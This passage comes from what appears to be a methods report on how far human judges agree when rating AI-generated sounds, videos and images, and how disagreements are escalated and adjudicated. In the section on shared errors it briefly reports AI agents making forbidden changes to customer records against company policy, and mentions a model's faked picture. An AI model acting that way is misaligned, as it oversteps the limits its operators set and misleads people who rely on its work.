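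A mean opinion score doesn't show how much the listeners agreed. A score of 3 could come from a panel that all answered "fair" or from one that split evenly between "excellent" and "bad". A narrow confidence interval shows that the panel's average opinion was measured precisely, not that its members agreed. The interval shrinks as more people take part, even if they disagree as much as before. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval is about ±0.4 with 25 listeners and ±0.1 with 400.

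What counts as "good" also depends on the purpose, since a recording that is good for a phone call may be poor for a film. The ITU (2016) sets out the minimum information researchers should publish with a mean opinion score so that others can interpret the score.

### MUSHRA's hidden reference and anchors

MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor", is a more demanding test. The ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), or Recommendation BS.1534, describes its use for systems that noticeably damage a sound, such as those that compress music heavily for streaming. The listener can switch freely between the original recording, labelled as the reference, and a set of unlabelled versions. The listener grades each unlabelled version from 0 to 100, on a scale with five equal bands from "bad" to "excellent".

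At least three of the unlabelled versions are checks. One is the hidden reference, an exact copy of the original. Two others are anchors, which are copies that the researchers have deliberately degraded. One anchor has no frequencies above 7 kHz, and the other has none above 3.5 kHz, so it sounds about as muffled as an old telephone line.

Because the researchers know what these versions are, they can recognise some grades as mistakes. The ITU tells them to exclude any listener who grades the hidden reference below 90 for more than 15% of the recordings, or the 7 kHz anchor above 90 for more than 15%. In a test with ten recordings, two mistakes of the same kind would exclude a listener. But if more than a quarter of the listeners grade the anchor above 90 for a particular recording, the filter probably did little damage to it, so that recording shouldn't count against anyone.

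These rules exclude people for mistakes researchers can demonstrate. Excluding people for disagreeing with the majority would be much worse, because it would raise the agreement figure whether or not the majority was right. The ITU advises researchers to find out the reason for other unusual grades, for example by asking the listener, and to delete a grade only if it was an error.

MUSHRA is hard to apply to open-ended work, which has no original to serve as the reference. Suppose researchers used a professional's coin sound instead. Listeners mainly grade "basic audio quality", which covers every difference they detect from the reference, so they would give a low grade to an equally good but different coin sound. The researchers would also have to exclude a judge who thought the professional's sound deserved only 80. The ITU complains that people often use the name MUSHRA for tests that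 have no reference or anchors.

Some of the method still works without an original. Researchers can play the same AI-generated sound twice under different labels and check whether a judge gives it similar grades. The ITU (2014) scores listeners on this reliability, on agreement, and on discrimination, which is the ability to hear differences between the test sounds.

### The other samples and the playback equipment

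A MUSHRA grade depends partly on the other versions in the same trial. ITU notes that listeners compare each version with the others as well as with the reference. They tend to form a rough impression first, then rank the versions by quality before grading them. Suppose Ana gives a slightly dull coin sound 70 when the other versions hiss badly. If the others were clean, she might rank the same sound last and give it 45. Neither grade would be a mistake, but with a pass mark of 60, the sound would pass only in the first test.

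Anchors reduce this problem because every trial includes the same known kinds of damage, but they can't remove it, since the choice of anchors also affects the grades. The ITU says researchers shouldn't use additional anchors to convert one test's grades to another test's scale. It also says a result is strictly valid only for the listeners who took part.

The order of the samples may also affect agreement. If every judge heard a terrible sound just before a mediocre one, they might all rate the mediocre one generously, and their agreement would partly reflect the order. The ITU recommends random orders for this reason.

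Judges also need to hear the same thing. In a MUSHRA session, listeners must all use headphones or all use loudspeakers. Skilled listeners match the loudness of the recordings beforehand. The researchers then set the playback level to 78 decibels, and each listener can change it by no more than four decibels. Without such rules, differences in equipment can cause disagreements that look like differences of opinion. Small laptop speakers produce little deep bass, so Ben might pass a sound because he can't hear a rumble that is obvious to Ana on headphones.

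Strict conditions make judgements more reliable but can make them less valid. If most players will hear the coin sound through a phone, a judge with studio headphones may fail it for a fault they wouldn't notice. The developer could avoid this by giving every judge the same model of phone. The ITU prefers expert listeners because they give reliable results faster, but it warns that screening listeners too strictly can make the results less relevant. It also recommends recordings of about ten seconds to avoid tiring people. That is long enough for one coin sound, but too short to test whether the sound is still bearable after five hundred hearings.

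### Generated speech in videos and conversations

*MTAVG-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people agree about videos of several characters talking, made by the AI generators Veo 3.1, Sora 2 and Wan 2.5. Three annotators, chosen at random from a team of 21, independently checked each video for faults in nine properties. The table gives their agreement before experts settled any disputes, measured by alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

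| Property | Examples of faults | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Speech quality | noise, gaps, artificial sounds | 0.88 |
| Lip-sync | a voice with no mouth movement | 0.82 |
| Camera | not following the person who is speaking | 0.80 |
| Character consistency | a face or voice that changes | 0.79 |
| Scene consistency | a sudden change of location | 0.78 |
| Video quality | blur, flicker, missing body parts | 0.76 |
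| Turn-taking | characters talking over each other | 0.71 |
| Who says what | a line from the wrong character | 0.68 |
| Expression | flat tone, gestures that don't fit | 0.65 |

Annotators agreed most on the sound quality of the speech and on lip sync, where faults such as a buzz or a voice from a closed mouth need little interpretation. They agreed least on expression, as one might expect, because people have different ideas about how much emotion a line needs. Agreement on who says what was almost as low, which is more surprising because the script gives a right answer. But to check it, an annotator has to follow several characters through a conversation and notice every missing, extra or misplaced line, so some of the disagreement probably came from annotators missing errors.

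Alpha, like kappa, tends to be lower when faults are very rare. In a random sample of 3,000 videos, people were satisfied with the speech quality in an average of 88% of the videos from these three generators, and with the expression in 70%. Speech faults were therefore rarer, so rarity probably doesn't explain why speech quality has the higher alpha. But Zhou and colleagues measured alpha on a different set of videos, after removing those with no apparent fault, so all nine figures might be different for an ordinary batch.

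Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, studied speech without video. They had pairs of AI speech models talk to each other in assigned roles, such as a doctor and a patient. Five experts listened to 100 of the conversations, with subtitles and the role instructions on screen. For 140 performances, they judged whether the model had stayed in its role, answering "yes", "partly" or "no". The researchers counted "partly" as a yes. The experts agreed in 77% to 88% of cases. The paper doesn't explain the range, which may run from the pair of experts who agreed least to the pair who agreed most.

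These percentages are lower than the Remote Labor Index's 94.4% but are probably stronger evidence of agreement. The study's automated judge rated the models as staying in role about 59% of the time. If the experts did so at the same rate, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and their chance-corrected agreement would be roughly 0.5 to 0.75. The estimates for the Remote Labor Index were all below 0.5.

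However, the results give little indication of how well people would agree about the quality of a generated voice, because the experts were judging what the models said and did. A model with a harsh, robotic voice could still stay in role. The automated judge matched the experts' majority verdict on 89.3% of the performances even though it read only a transcript.

### Checking what an image contains

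Separating content from quality helps when judging images, because whether a picture shows three cups on a table has a right answer, while whether it is a good picture of them depends partly on taste.

In *ConceptMix*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested how well people agree about what an image shows, using images from older generators such as DALL·E 3. Each prompt asked for an object and one to seven other concepts, such as colours, numbers, textures and positions. Five people judged each of 350 images. They first judged whether the image matched the prompt overall, then answered a yes/no question about each concept, and couldn't go back to change their overall verdict.

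Pairwise agreement averaged 85% but was noticeably lower when the prompt had five or six further concepts. In one case, three people accepted and two rejected an image meant to show a tiny elephant to the left of a tiny white broccoli, although the instructions were to judge "tiny" against an object's normal size.

Agreement can fall as prompts get longer, even if each detail is easy to check. Suppose an image gets every detail in the prompt right, and each judge independently has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. Two judges would give the same overall verdict 89% of the time if the prompt had two details, but only 72% of the time if it had six.

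In about 9% of cases, people's overall verdict on an image also conflicted with their answers about its individual concepts. In 4.5% they accepted the image but then said at least one concept was missing, which suggests they had overlooked something the first time. In 4.9% they rejected the image but then accepted every concept. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because the questions didn't cover everything in the prompts. For example, a few prompts asked for "a single" object, but no question checked that there was only one.

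Wu and colleagues report how often the human majority matched their automated judge, GPT-4o, but not how well people agreed with one another on each type of concept. The majority matched GPT-4o 91% of the time for objects, 86% for colours and 83% for numbers, but only 74% for styles and 73% for positions. The lower figures might come from GPT-4o's mistakes, but people also found some of these questions hard. Some said that impressionism was difficult to recognise. Others couldn't tell whether a phone "in front of the table" had to be nearer than the table's front edge or only had to cover part of the table. A question about content has a clear answer only if the judges agree on what its words mean, as with the plural "sections" in the rubric for guide canes.

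The content checks in *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) require some knowledge of the world. For a picture of a torii, the gate at the entrance to a Japanese shrine, one check is whether the gate has two upright pillars and a crossbar on top. Another is whether it has the features of a traditional torii, which rules out a Chinese archway. Five people independently answered 288 checks on 50 images. All five agreed on 82.6% of the checks, and alpha was 0.77. Average pairwise agreement, calculated from the published vote counts, was 91.6%.

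### Rating quality and taste

Yu and colleagues also collected ratings of more open-ended images. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5 on three properties: image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction. Before any review of disagreements, their ratings split as follows:

| Difference between highest and lowest rating | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0% |
| One point | 30.2% |
| Two points or more | 12.8% |

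Alpha for these ratings was 0.72. The instructions were meant to keep the properties separate. Raters could lower the image quality score only for a visible defect, such as blur or a distorted shape, and not for a factual error alone. Overall satisfaction was harder to define because raters had to weigh all the properties together. One Midjourney picture scored 1 for correct knowledge, 4 for aesthetics and 2 for overall satisfaction. On a task where facts mattered less, good aesthetics could make up for a small error, so raters had to decide each time how much the facts mattered.

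The study gives only one alpha for all three properties, so it can't show whether people agreed more about blur than about beauty. The procedure may also have brought the ratings closer together. The raters trained together, discussed their disagreements in a trial round, and passed a test against reference ratings. While rating, they could also see what the automated judge had found in the image.

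The published alpha of 0.72 must count a 3 and a 4 as closer than a 1 and a 5, although the paper doesn't specify this. Based on the table, two raters gave exactly the same rating 67% to 71% of the time. With five possible ratings, chance agreement is at least 20%, so an alpha that treated all disagreements alike could be no higher than 0.64.

### Which properties do judges agree on?

People generally agree most on whether something specific is present, such as noise in a voice, a voice without lip movement or an object in a picture. They agree less when they have to interpret what they see or hear, as when they judge expression. However, annotators of the talking videos agreed less about video quality than about the camera, even though blur and flicker are visible. These flaws come in degrees, and people may differ on how much is acceptable.

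Similarly low agreement scores can have different causes. In the talking videos, alpha was 0.65 for expression and 0.68 for who says what. A second viewing might resolve many disagreements about who spoke a line, because one annotator could point out what the other had missed. It would probably resolve fewer disagreements about expression, where both annotators may have noticed the same gesture but only one thought it looked stiff. Clearer definitions can help with words such as "tiny", but they can't fully specify how much feeling a line of dialogue needs.

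Judges will probably miss less if they have fewer things to check at once. The ITU recommends that listeners grade only one property in each trial, because several questions at once can overload or confuse them. This takes longer, and a benchmark that reports a pass rate still has to combine the separate answers into one verdict.

Ana and Ben would probably agree on whether the coin sound had a click, and they could measure its length. Example recordings would help them agree on what a 1980s console sounds like. "Bright" would leave more room for disagreement. They would have the most trouble judging whether players could bear the sound after hearing it five hundred times, because they would have to predict other people's reactions as well as their own.

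### Comparing figures from different studies

It is tempting to put the published figures in order and conclude that people judge one medium more reliably than another:

| Study | What people judged | Judges per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | whether an image matches its prompt | 5 | 85% pairwise |
| Yu and colleagues, content | whether one detail is correct | 5 | 83% unanimous, alpha 0.77 |
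| Yu and colleagues, ratings | quality, aesthetics and satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 57% unanimous, alpha 0.72 |
| Zhou and colleagues | faults in videos with speech | 3 | alpha 0.65 to 0.88 |
| Kim and colleagues | whether a speech model stayed in role | 5 | 77% to 88% |

In the two rows from Yu and colleagues, the size of the gap in agreement depends on the measure. People agreed almost as well about quality and taste as about content by alpha (0.72 compared with 0.77), but much less by exact pairwise agreement (67–71% compared with 92%). The alphas are closer partly because the one for ratings counts near misses as partial agreement.

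But exact agreement isn't a fair comparison either, because a five-point scale gives people more ways to differ than a yes/no question. If Yu and colleagues turned the ratings into pass/fail verdicts with a pass mark of 4, raters who gave a 4 and a 5 would agree, while those who gave a 3 and a 4 would still disagree. At least 57% of verdicts would be unanimous, but the exact share would depend on where the ratings fell. The unanimous shares also come from panels of different sizes, with five people for the content checks and three for the ratings.

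Like kappa, alpha depends on the batch of samples. Suppose judges grade sounds from 0 to 100 and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the sounds' true quality also has a standard deviation of 10, alpha is about 0.5. If that rises to 20, alpha is about 0.8, although the judges are no more accurate. Adding a few obviously terrible sounds would therefore raise alpha. When the ITU scores listeners on agreement and reliability, it leaves out the anchors and the hidden reference so that these easy cases can't improve a listener's score.

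Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. Zhou and colleagues' annotators came from one team and judged speech quality and expression in the same videos, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.65 is fairly good evidence of a real difference. To compare sounds with images, researchers would need one panel to judge both on the same scale, using batches with similar pass rates and ranges of quality.

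## How are disagreements escalated, and which errors does that catch?

When judges disagree about an output, someone has to decide which verdict stands. The procedure for deciding affects the pass rate and determines which mistakes people notice. Some of the best-documented procedures come from teams checking test questions or labels, but they would also work for coin sounds.

### Who has the deciding voice?

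Three judges voting pass or fail always produce a majority, but with more options all three can differ. In the Remote Labor Index, three judges compare the outputs of two AI systems. If one judge picks the first output, another picks the second and the third calls it a tie, Mazeika and colleagues record a tie. In one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of the safety of AI tutors, three people labelled each item. A senior researcher decided the 152 of 3,600 cases in which all three chose different labels.

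A majority vote takes less time if a tie-breaking judge votes only when the first two judges disagree, since a third pass/fail vote can't change the result when the first two match. At the Remote Labor Index's average of 11.4 minutes per verdict, three verdicts on each of 240 projects would take 137 hours, while two would take 91 hours plus the tie-breaks. But a judge who receives only disputed cases knows that each one is doubtful, and this may affect the verdict. In two other stages of *SafeTutors*, the two original annotators discussed their disagreements first, and the senior researcher decided only if they couldn't agree.

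Some teams don't escalate disagreements. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), two reviewers check AI-generated test questions, and a question fails if either reviewer fails it, so the stricter verdict always stands.

Disagreements can also go to a senior expert, whose decision is binding. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for a collection of olympiad science problems with several images each. One annotator prepares a problem and a blinded auditor checks it. The problem goes to the expert if the two give opposite verdicts on its validity, or if their ratings on a five-point scale differ by at least two points. The expert reads the full history, then keeps the original version, adopts the auditor's or rewrites the problem.

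The two-point threshold saves a lot of expert time. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded flawed proofs from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Escalating every difference would send 42% of those proofs to a senior judge, compared with 15% under a two-point threshold. But on a benchmark with a pass mark, the two-point threshold could miss one-point differences that change the verdict.

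The original judges can also resolve a disagreement themselves. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people judged 120 conversations between an AI agent and a customer of an airline or a shop. They answered three yes/no questions about each conversation, such as whether the agent followed company policy, and differed on at least one question in 62 conversations. They then met, reviewed the evidence and wrote a justification for each final answer. One judge was Im, the study's only author, and the other worked at the same organisation. This method needs no third person, but nobody brings a fresh view, and the more forceful judge may win the discussion.

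A joint review also needs a rule for cases that stay unresolved. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined labels marking whether a text contains invented claims. If they still disagreed after discussion, the final label was decided by a five-way vote: their two labels, the original and those of two AI models. On a yes/no question, the two people's votes cancel out, so the two models can outvote the original label.

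Other teams begin with a larger panel. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five software engineers checked each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. They escalated disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review. The confidence rule can catch cases where all five agree but none is sure, though it misses any mistake that all five make confidently.

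Sometimes evidence can settle a disagreement without another person's judgement. In *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), a study of whether chatbots keep to constraints set in a conversation, two raters disagreed on 15 samples in one set. The researchers settled all 15 with mechanical checks fixed in advance, such as whether a revoked definition was present. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) used medical experts' judgement and a check against authoritative publications to assess disputed errors in medical answers. A measurement could settle whether a game's coin sound lasts less than half a second, but not whether players will tire of it.

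| Procedure | Example | Deciding voice | Does the final judge see earlier verdicts? | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | Mazeika and colleagues | three equal votes | no | three verdicts on every output |
| Discussion, then a third judge | *SafeTutors* | the pair, or a senior researcher | the pair do | two verdicts, then a discussion of each dispute |
| Binding senior decision | Chen and colleagues | the senior expert | yes | two reviews, then an expert review of each dispute |
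| Joint inspection | Im | the two original judges | yes | two verdicts, then both judges' time on each dispute |
| Larger panel | OpenAI | not stated for escalated cases | not stated | five verdicts, then further review of some cases |

Seeing the earlier verdicts helps a senior judge find the point in dispute. If Ana failed a sound because of a click that Ben didn't mention, the senior judge can listen for it. But the senior judge may also defer to Ana because she is more experienced, and then the final verdict adds little new evidence about the sound. OpenAI had its engineers form their own judgement from the task, its tests and the reference solution before reading an automated analysis. A senior judge could do the same by recording a verdict before opening the case history.

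### A worked example

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 1,000 coin sounds, of which 100 are acceptable. Each passes 80% of the acceptable sounds and 5% of the others, and their errors are independent.

| | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| Ana and Ben disagree | 32 | 86 | 118 |
| Both fail | 4 | 812 | 816 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two judges agree on 88% of the sounds and escalate about 118. One judge is wrong in each escalated case, so a perfect senior judge would correct all of these mistakes. The judges don't escalate the six sounds on which they make the same mistake, because they agree that four acceptable sounds should fail and two unacceptable ones should pass.

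Escalation works very well here. Ana alone would make 65 errors, because she would fail 20 acceptable sounds and pass 45 unacceptable ones. With escalation to a perfect senior judge, only six errors remain. The result is less good if the third judge is no more accurate than Ana and Ben:

| Procedure | Acceptable sounds passed | Unacceptable sounds passed | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80 | 45 | 1,000 |
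| Two judges, either can fail a sound | 64 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Two judges and an equally accurate tie-breaker | 90 | 7 | 2,118 |
| Three equally accurate judges throughout | 90 | 7 | 3,000 |
| Two judges and a perfect senior judge | 96 | 2 | 2,118 |

Letting either judge fail a sound removes nearly all the false passes, but it also rejects more than a third of the acceptable sounds. Adding a third judge only when the first two disagree gives the same results as using three judges for every sound, with about 30% fewer verdicts.

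### Errors that judges share

Another 20 sounds are near copies of a sound from an old commercial game. The developer can't use them, but neither Ana nor Ben has played the game, so they both pass all 20.

Escalating disagreements catches only the errors that judges don't share, so none of the copies reaches the senior judge. Ana and Ben still escalate 118 sounds, but undetected errors rise from 6 to 26. Their agreement rises slightly, from 88.3% to 88.5%. Of the 86 sounds that both now pass, 22 are unacceptable.

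Adding judges who share a blind spot doesn't help. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that when a bias affects several people or AI models, a method that treats repeated judgements as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. In the coin sounds example, if all errors were independent, a sound that Ana and Ben both passed would be 97% likely to be acceptable, and a pass from Chloe would raise this to 99.8%. With the 20 copies in the batch, the true figure is 74% after two passes and 72% after three. It falls because Chloe rejects some of the good sounds but passes every copy, since she has never played the game either.

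When several judges in a row pass a sound, either it is good or it has a flaw that these judges can't detect. Another judge of the same kind would probably pass it in either case, so a further pass wouldn't show which explanation is right. *JABER* therefore allows for other steps, such as getting a fresh label instead of asking someone to inspect the existing one, or sending the case to arbitration. For the coin sounds, the useful step would be to ask someone who knows old games or to search for matching recordings.

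Ospanov and colleagues found a shared error of this kind in an automated judge. They had Gemini 3 Pro grade 48 flawed olympiad proofs 16 times each. On a 7-point scale, its grades were on average 1.35 points too high with a single attempt and 1.38 points too high with the most common of the 16 grades. All 16 attempts gave full marks to one proof that the experts had graded 5, because the model treated a real algebraic error as a typo. The average error fell to 0.34 points when they had the model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then assess how strong each argument was.

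Escalation would have caught few of these errors in Im's study. The automated judge, GPT-4.1 mini, evaluated each conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so escalating its disagreements would send people fewer than 2% of the conversations. Yet compared with the human labels, it wrongly passed an estimated 40% of all conversations when the question was whether the agent had handled the request correctly. It passed all 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change to a customer's records, such as cancelling a reservation against company policy. Two people would probably share fewer errors than two runs of one model, but people with the same training, instructions and equipment can still share some. For example, two judges would both miss GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture if neither opened the 3D model.

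### Random checks of agreed cases

The only way to find shared errors is to check some of the cases on which judges agree. Chen and colleagues did this as well as escalating disagreements. Each week, senior reviewers who didn't know who the annotators were re-evaluated a random 5% of the problems the annotators had worked on, spread across problem types, difficulty levels and sources.

A 5% check is too small to remove many errors. In the example with the copied sounds, Ana and Ben agree on about 902 sounds, so a 5% sample contains 45. That sample would include one or two errors on average, and none about a quarter of the time. Even if the senior judge found no errors in those 45, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The check is meant to estimate how common shared errors are, which requires combining the results of many small checks or running a larger one.

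The developer could catch more errors with the same effort by checking a larger share of the agreed passes than of the agreed fails. About a quarter of the agreed passes are wrong, compared with only 0.5% of the agreed fails. A random sample of 43 of the 86 agreed passes would contain about 11 errors. The developer would still need to sample some agreed fails, because the four acceptable sounds among them are 4% of all the acceptable sounds. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer would need to weight each group by its size. Im used this method to select the 120 conversations from a total of 2,160. He grouped them partly by how the automated evaluators had agreed or disagreed, sampled from each group, and weighted the results to represent the full set.

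Checking a random sample of agreed verdicts doesn't help if the checker has the same blind spot as the original judges. A senior judge who has never heard an old game will confirm the verdict on every sound copied from it and report that agreed verdicts are very reliable. The checker needs different knowledge, better equipment or more time than the original judges had.

A second check can also catch an item that both annotators wrongly accepted in the first. In *SafeTutors*, annotators first decided whether a test question was valid, and in a later stage whether it matched the risk it was meant to test. Of the 1,500 questions, 57 passed the first stage but not the second. A senior researcher reviewed those 57 and removed 21.

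### Checking only the passes

Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass because false passes can inflate "autoflation", their measure of the percentage by which AI would reduce the cost of completing all 240 projects. For each project, the measure uses the cheapest acceptable work, whether from the human professional or any of the AI systems. If evaluators wrongly passed one system's work on a $10,000 project, it would count as a saving of nearly $10,000, even if every other system failed. False passes on different projects also add up as researchers test more systems.

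Checking only the outputs that judges passed makes sense for this measure, but it can't restore acceptable work that they rejected. Even a perfect check therefore gives only a minimum for the true pass rate.

When passes are rare, even a few wrongly failed outputs can noticeably change the pass rate. The seven set-ups in the original study had 27 passes among 1,680 outputs, an average of 1.6%. If just 1% of the other 1,653 outputs were really acceptable, the true average would be 2.6%. Rechecking them all would take over 300 hours at 11.4 minutes each. It would be quicker to start with the outputs that failed despite one vote to pass. Based on the published agreement figure, there were probably between 67 and 141 of these, which would take 13 to 27 hours to recheck. Rechecking a random sample of the unanimous fails could then show whether all three judges had rejected much acceptable work.

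At today's higher pass rates, rechecking the fails would take a similar amount of work to rechecking the passes. Fable 5.2's published rate of 41.3% corresponds to about 99 passes and 141 fails. False rejections also lower the measured pass rate more when more of the outputs are acceptable. With judges as accurate as Ana and Ben, a majority of three rejects about 10% of acceptable outputs. Even after a perfect check of the passes, a system with 10% acceptable outputs would have a measured rate of 9%, and one with 40% would have a measured rate of 36%.

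OpenAI's audit was similarly one-sided. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as possibly broken, and the engineers reviewed only those. They judged 249 to be broken, but could not have found any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people re-judged items from existing benchmarks only where at least one of two automated judges disagreed with the benchmark's label. If both judges matched a wrong label, nobody re-examined it. The study therefore describes the accuracy calculated from the corrected labels as "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy".

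### Agreement before adjudication

Adjudication gives each output one final verdict, so it removes the disagreement that an agreement figure is supposed to measure. If Ana and Ben meet, settle their 118 disputes and change their recorded verdicts to match, their agreement becomes 100%, but they are no better at judging sounds than before. Another pair like them would still disagree on about 12% of a new batch.

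Comparing each judge with the final verdict inflates the figure too, because the judge helped to produce that verdict. If Chloe also judged the original 1,000 sounds, and was as accurate as Ana and Ben, any two of them would agree 88% of the time on average, but each would match the majority 94% of the time. So it matters that Scale Labs mentions the majority vote when it describes the Remote Labor Index's 94.4% agreement.

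In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents act in risky situations, three annotators independently labelled each of 243 items. They were unanimous on 165, split two to one on 67, and chose three different labels on the other 11. Average pairwise agreement was 77%, and alpha was 0.74. Reviewers then decided the unresolved cases, but the researchers kept the annotators' original labels and stored the final ones separately. If they had compared the annotators with the final labels rather than with each other, agreement would have been 86% to 88%, assuming that the reviewers followed the majority where there was one.

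Im also kept the original verdicts and calculated agreement from them. The two judges agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.69. They agreed on whether it had followed company policy in only 65%. They met to clarify the policy question and then judged all the conversations again independently. Agreement on that question rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31, because both judges now answered "yes" more often. Neither judge saw the other's new answers, but the meeting had already brought their standards closer, so the second verdicts show how well two judges agree after such a meeting, not how well two newcomers would agree from the written instructions.

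Im had kept the original verdicts and could therefore test whether adjudication had affected the study's conclusions. The two judges had settled disagreements about 80 of the 360 answers in their final meeting. Im left those out and compared the automated evaluators with the judges on the remaining 280, where the judges had agreed independently. The main conclusions did not change. This test can detect only errors in how the judges settled their disagreements, because any mistakes they shared are still among the 280.

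## Does discussion make verdicts more accurate, or only more uniform?

When two judges settle a dispute by discussion, at least one of them has to change their mind. Suppose Ana and Ben judge 1,000 coin sounds, then discuss the 118 they disagreed about until they agree on every one. If whoever is right always persuades the other, the discussion works as well as escalation to a perfect senior judge. They would reach the same full agreement if Ana always got her way because she argued more forcefully, but the final verdicts would then be her original ones.

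Their agreement after the discussion therefore can't show whether talking helped. Finding out requires comparing their verdicts with something outside the pair, such as another pair's verdicts on the same sounds or a known right answer.

### Agreement with a group's own consensus

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three experts evaluate software written by three AI systems. Each system attempted 55 tasks with a total of 365 requirements, such as producing images at a particular resolution. The experts discussed basic standards, then separately judged whether the software met each requirement, which took about 58 hours in all. Any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. They then debated until they reached a consensus, which took another 28.5 hours.

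The researchers used this consensus to estimate the experts' errors. For a system called GPT-Pilot, one expert differed from the consensus on 23.8% of requirements, but the majority vote of all three experts differed on 6.0%. For the other two systems, the majority vote differed on 4.9% and 5.7%.

Zhuge and colleagues accept that the consensus may contain errors. They argue that if it is close to the truth, the majority vote should match it better than any single expert does, and it did. But the same thing would happen if outvoted experts simply gave in to their two colleagues. The published error rates imply that the experts split on between 100 and 144 of GPT-Pilot's requirements, and that the consensus followed the majority in about 85% or more of those splits, which fits either explanation. The 6% is the share of requirements on which the debate overturned the majority, and nobody knows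 how many of those reversals were correct.

The debate may have corrected real mistakes. Zhuge and colleagues say that people easily miss signs of small but severe bugs, and that the experts could admit an error when someone else showed them the evidence. They add that some disagreements arose because people resolved an ambiguity differently. In those cases, the consensus shows only which interpretation prevailed.

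Debate also took less time than a larger panel would have. The first round took about 19 hours per expert, so two more experts would have added about 39 hours, compared with 28.5 for the debate.

### Comparing separate groups

Suppose Chloe and Dan, who are as accurate as Ana and Ben, judge the same 1,000 sounds and discuss their own disputes. If whoever is right always wins the argument, the two pairs will agree on about 99% of the sounds. If the more forceful judge always wins, the pairs will agree on only 88%, the same rate as for two judges who never discuss their verdicts.

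This comparison can show that discussion failed but not that it succeeded, because both pairs could make the same mistake. For example, if none of the four people has played the old game that some of the sounds were copied from, both pairs will pass every copy.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, made a comparison of this kind for image editing, in which a model changes a picture according to an instruction. Four experts ranked edited images alone, and four pairs ranked the same images after discussing them. The table shows how often separate experts, or separate pairs, gave the same ranking, by the study's strictest measure:

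| Property | Single experts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Leaving the rest of the image unchanged | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% |

Agreement rose most on whether the rest of the image was left unchanged. Luo and colleagues explain that one person can easily overlook a slightly distorted background, but a partner may notice it. Agreement on overall quality, which they consider more subjective, rose almost as much. Finding overlooked faults may explain this gain too, since a distorted background also lowers overall quality, but the pairs may also have avoided extreme opinions.

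Two people can be more consistent than one even without discussion, because their errors partly cancel out. In the earlier model of borderline cases, two judges agree on about 80% of sounds when half the sounds pass. Replacing each judge with a pair that averaged its members' impressions would raise agreement to 85%. Luo and colleagues didn't include pairs who combined their rankings without talking, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from discussion. The pairs also typically spent more time on each sample, which could explain part of the gain.

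Luo and colleagues also report that the average pair matched the majority vote at least 97% of the time on each property. This is weaker evidence, because each pair's own ranking counted towards the majority. Single experts did nearly as well on the same test, averaging 95% to 98%.

### Two committees at a conference

Mazeika and colleagues say that the Remote Labor Index's holistic method draws on how experts review research papers and grant applications. Researchers have tested whether separate groups of such reviewers reach the same decisions after discussion.

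In 2014, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and in 2021 it did so again with 882 papers. Reviewers scored each paper, received the authors' replies, and discussed the paper within their own committee. The replies and discussion barely brought the two committees closer together. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* reports that the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before the replies and discussion and 0.586 afterward.

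The two committees' final decisions differed on 23.0% of the papers. Kappa was 0.34, almost the same as the 0.33 from 2014. On 24 papers, one committee unanimously favoured acceptance and the other unanimously opposed it, so the decision would have looked clear to anyone who saw only one committee.

These figures may slightly understate the value of discussion. Some authors put more effort into replying to the committee that had given them higher scores, which could have made the two committees disagree more. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the more favourable committee.

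The committees agreed even less on which papers were outstanding. One recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special recognition and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. They still agreed on 94.6% of the 882 papers, because neither selected the great majority, but kappa was only 0.08. The raw agreement is almost the same as the Remote Labor Index's 94.4%, and as in that index, the share selected was very low, at about 3%.

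### Four grant panels

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, recruited 42 scientists to review 25 cancer research applications in four panels. They followed the procedure of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research. Before the meeting, three assigned reviewers on a panel scored each application from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed only the better-scoring half, and all its members gave final scores.

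The researchers measured agreement with alpha, both among the members of each panel and between panels:

| | Before discussion, all applications | Before discussion, only those later discussed | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.09 | −0.22 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

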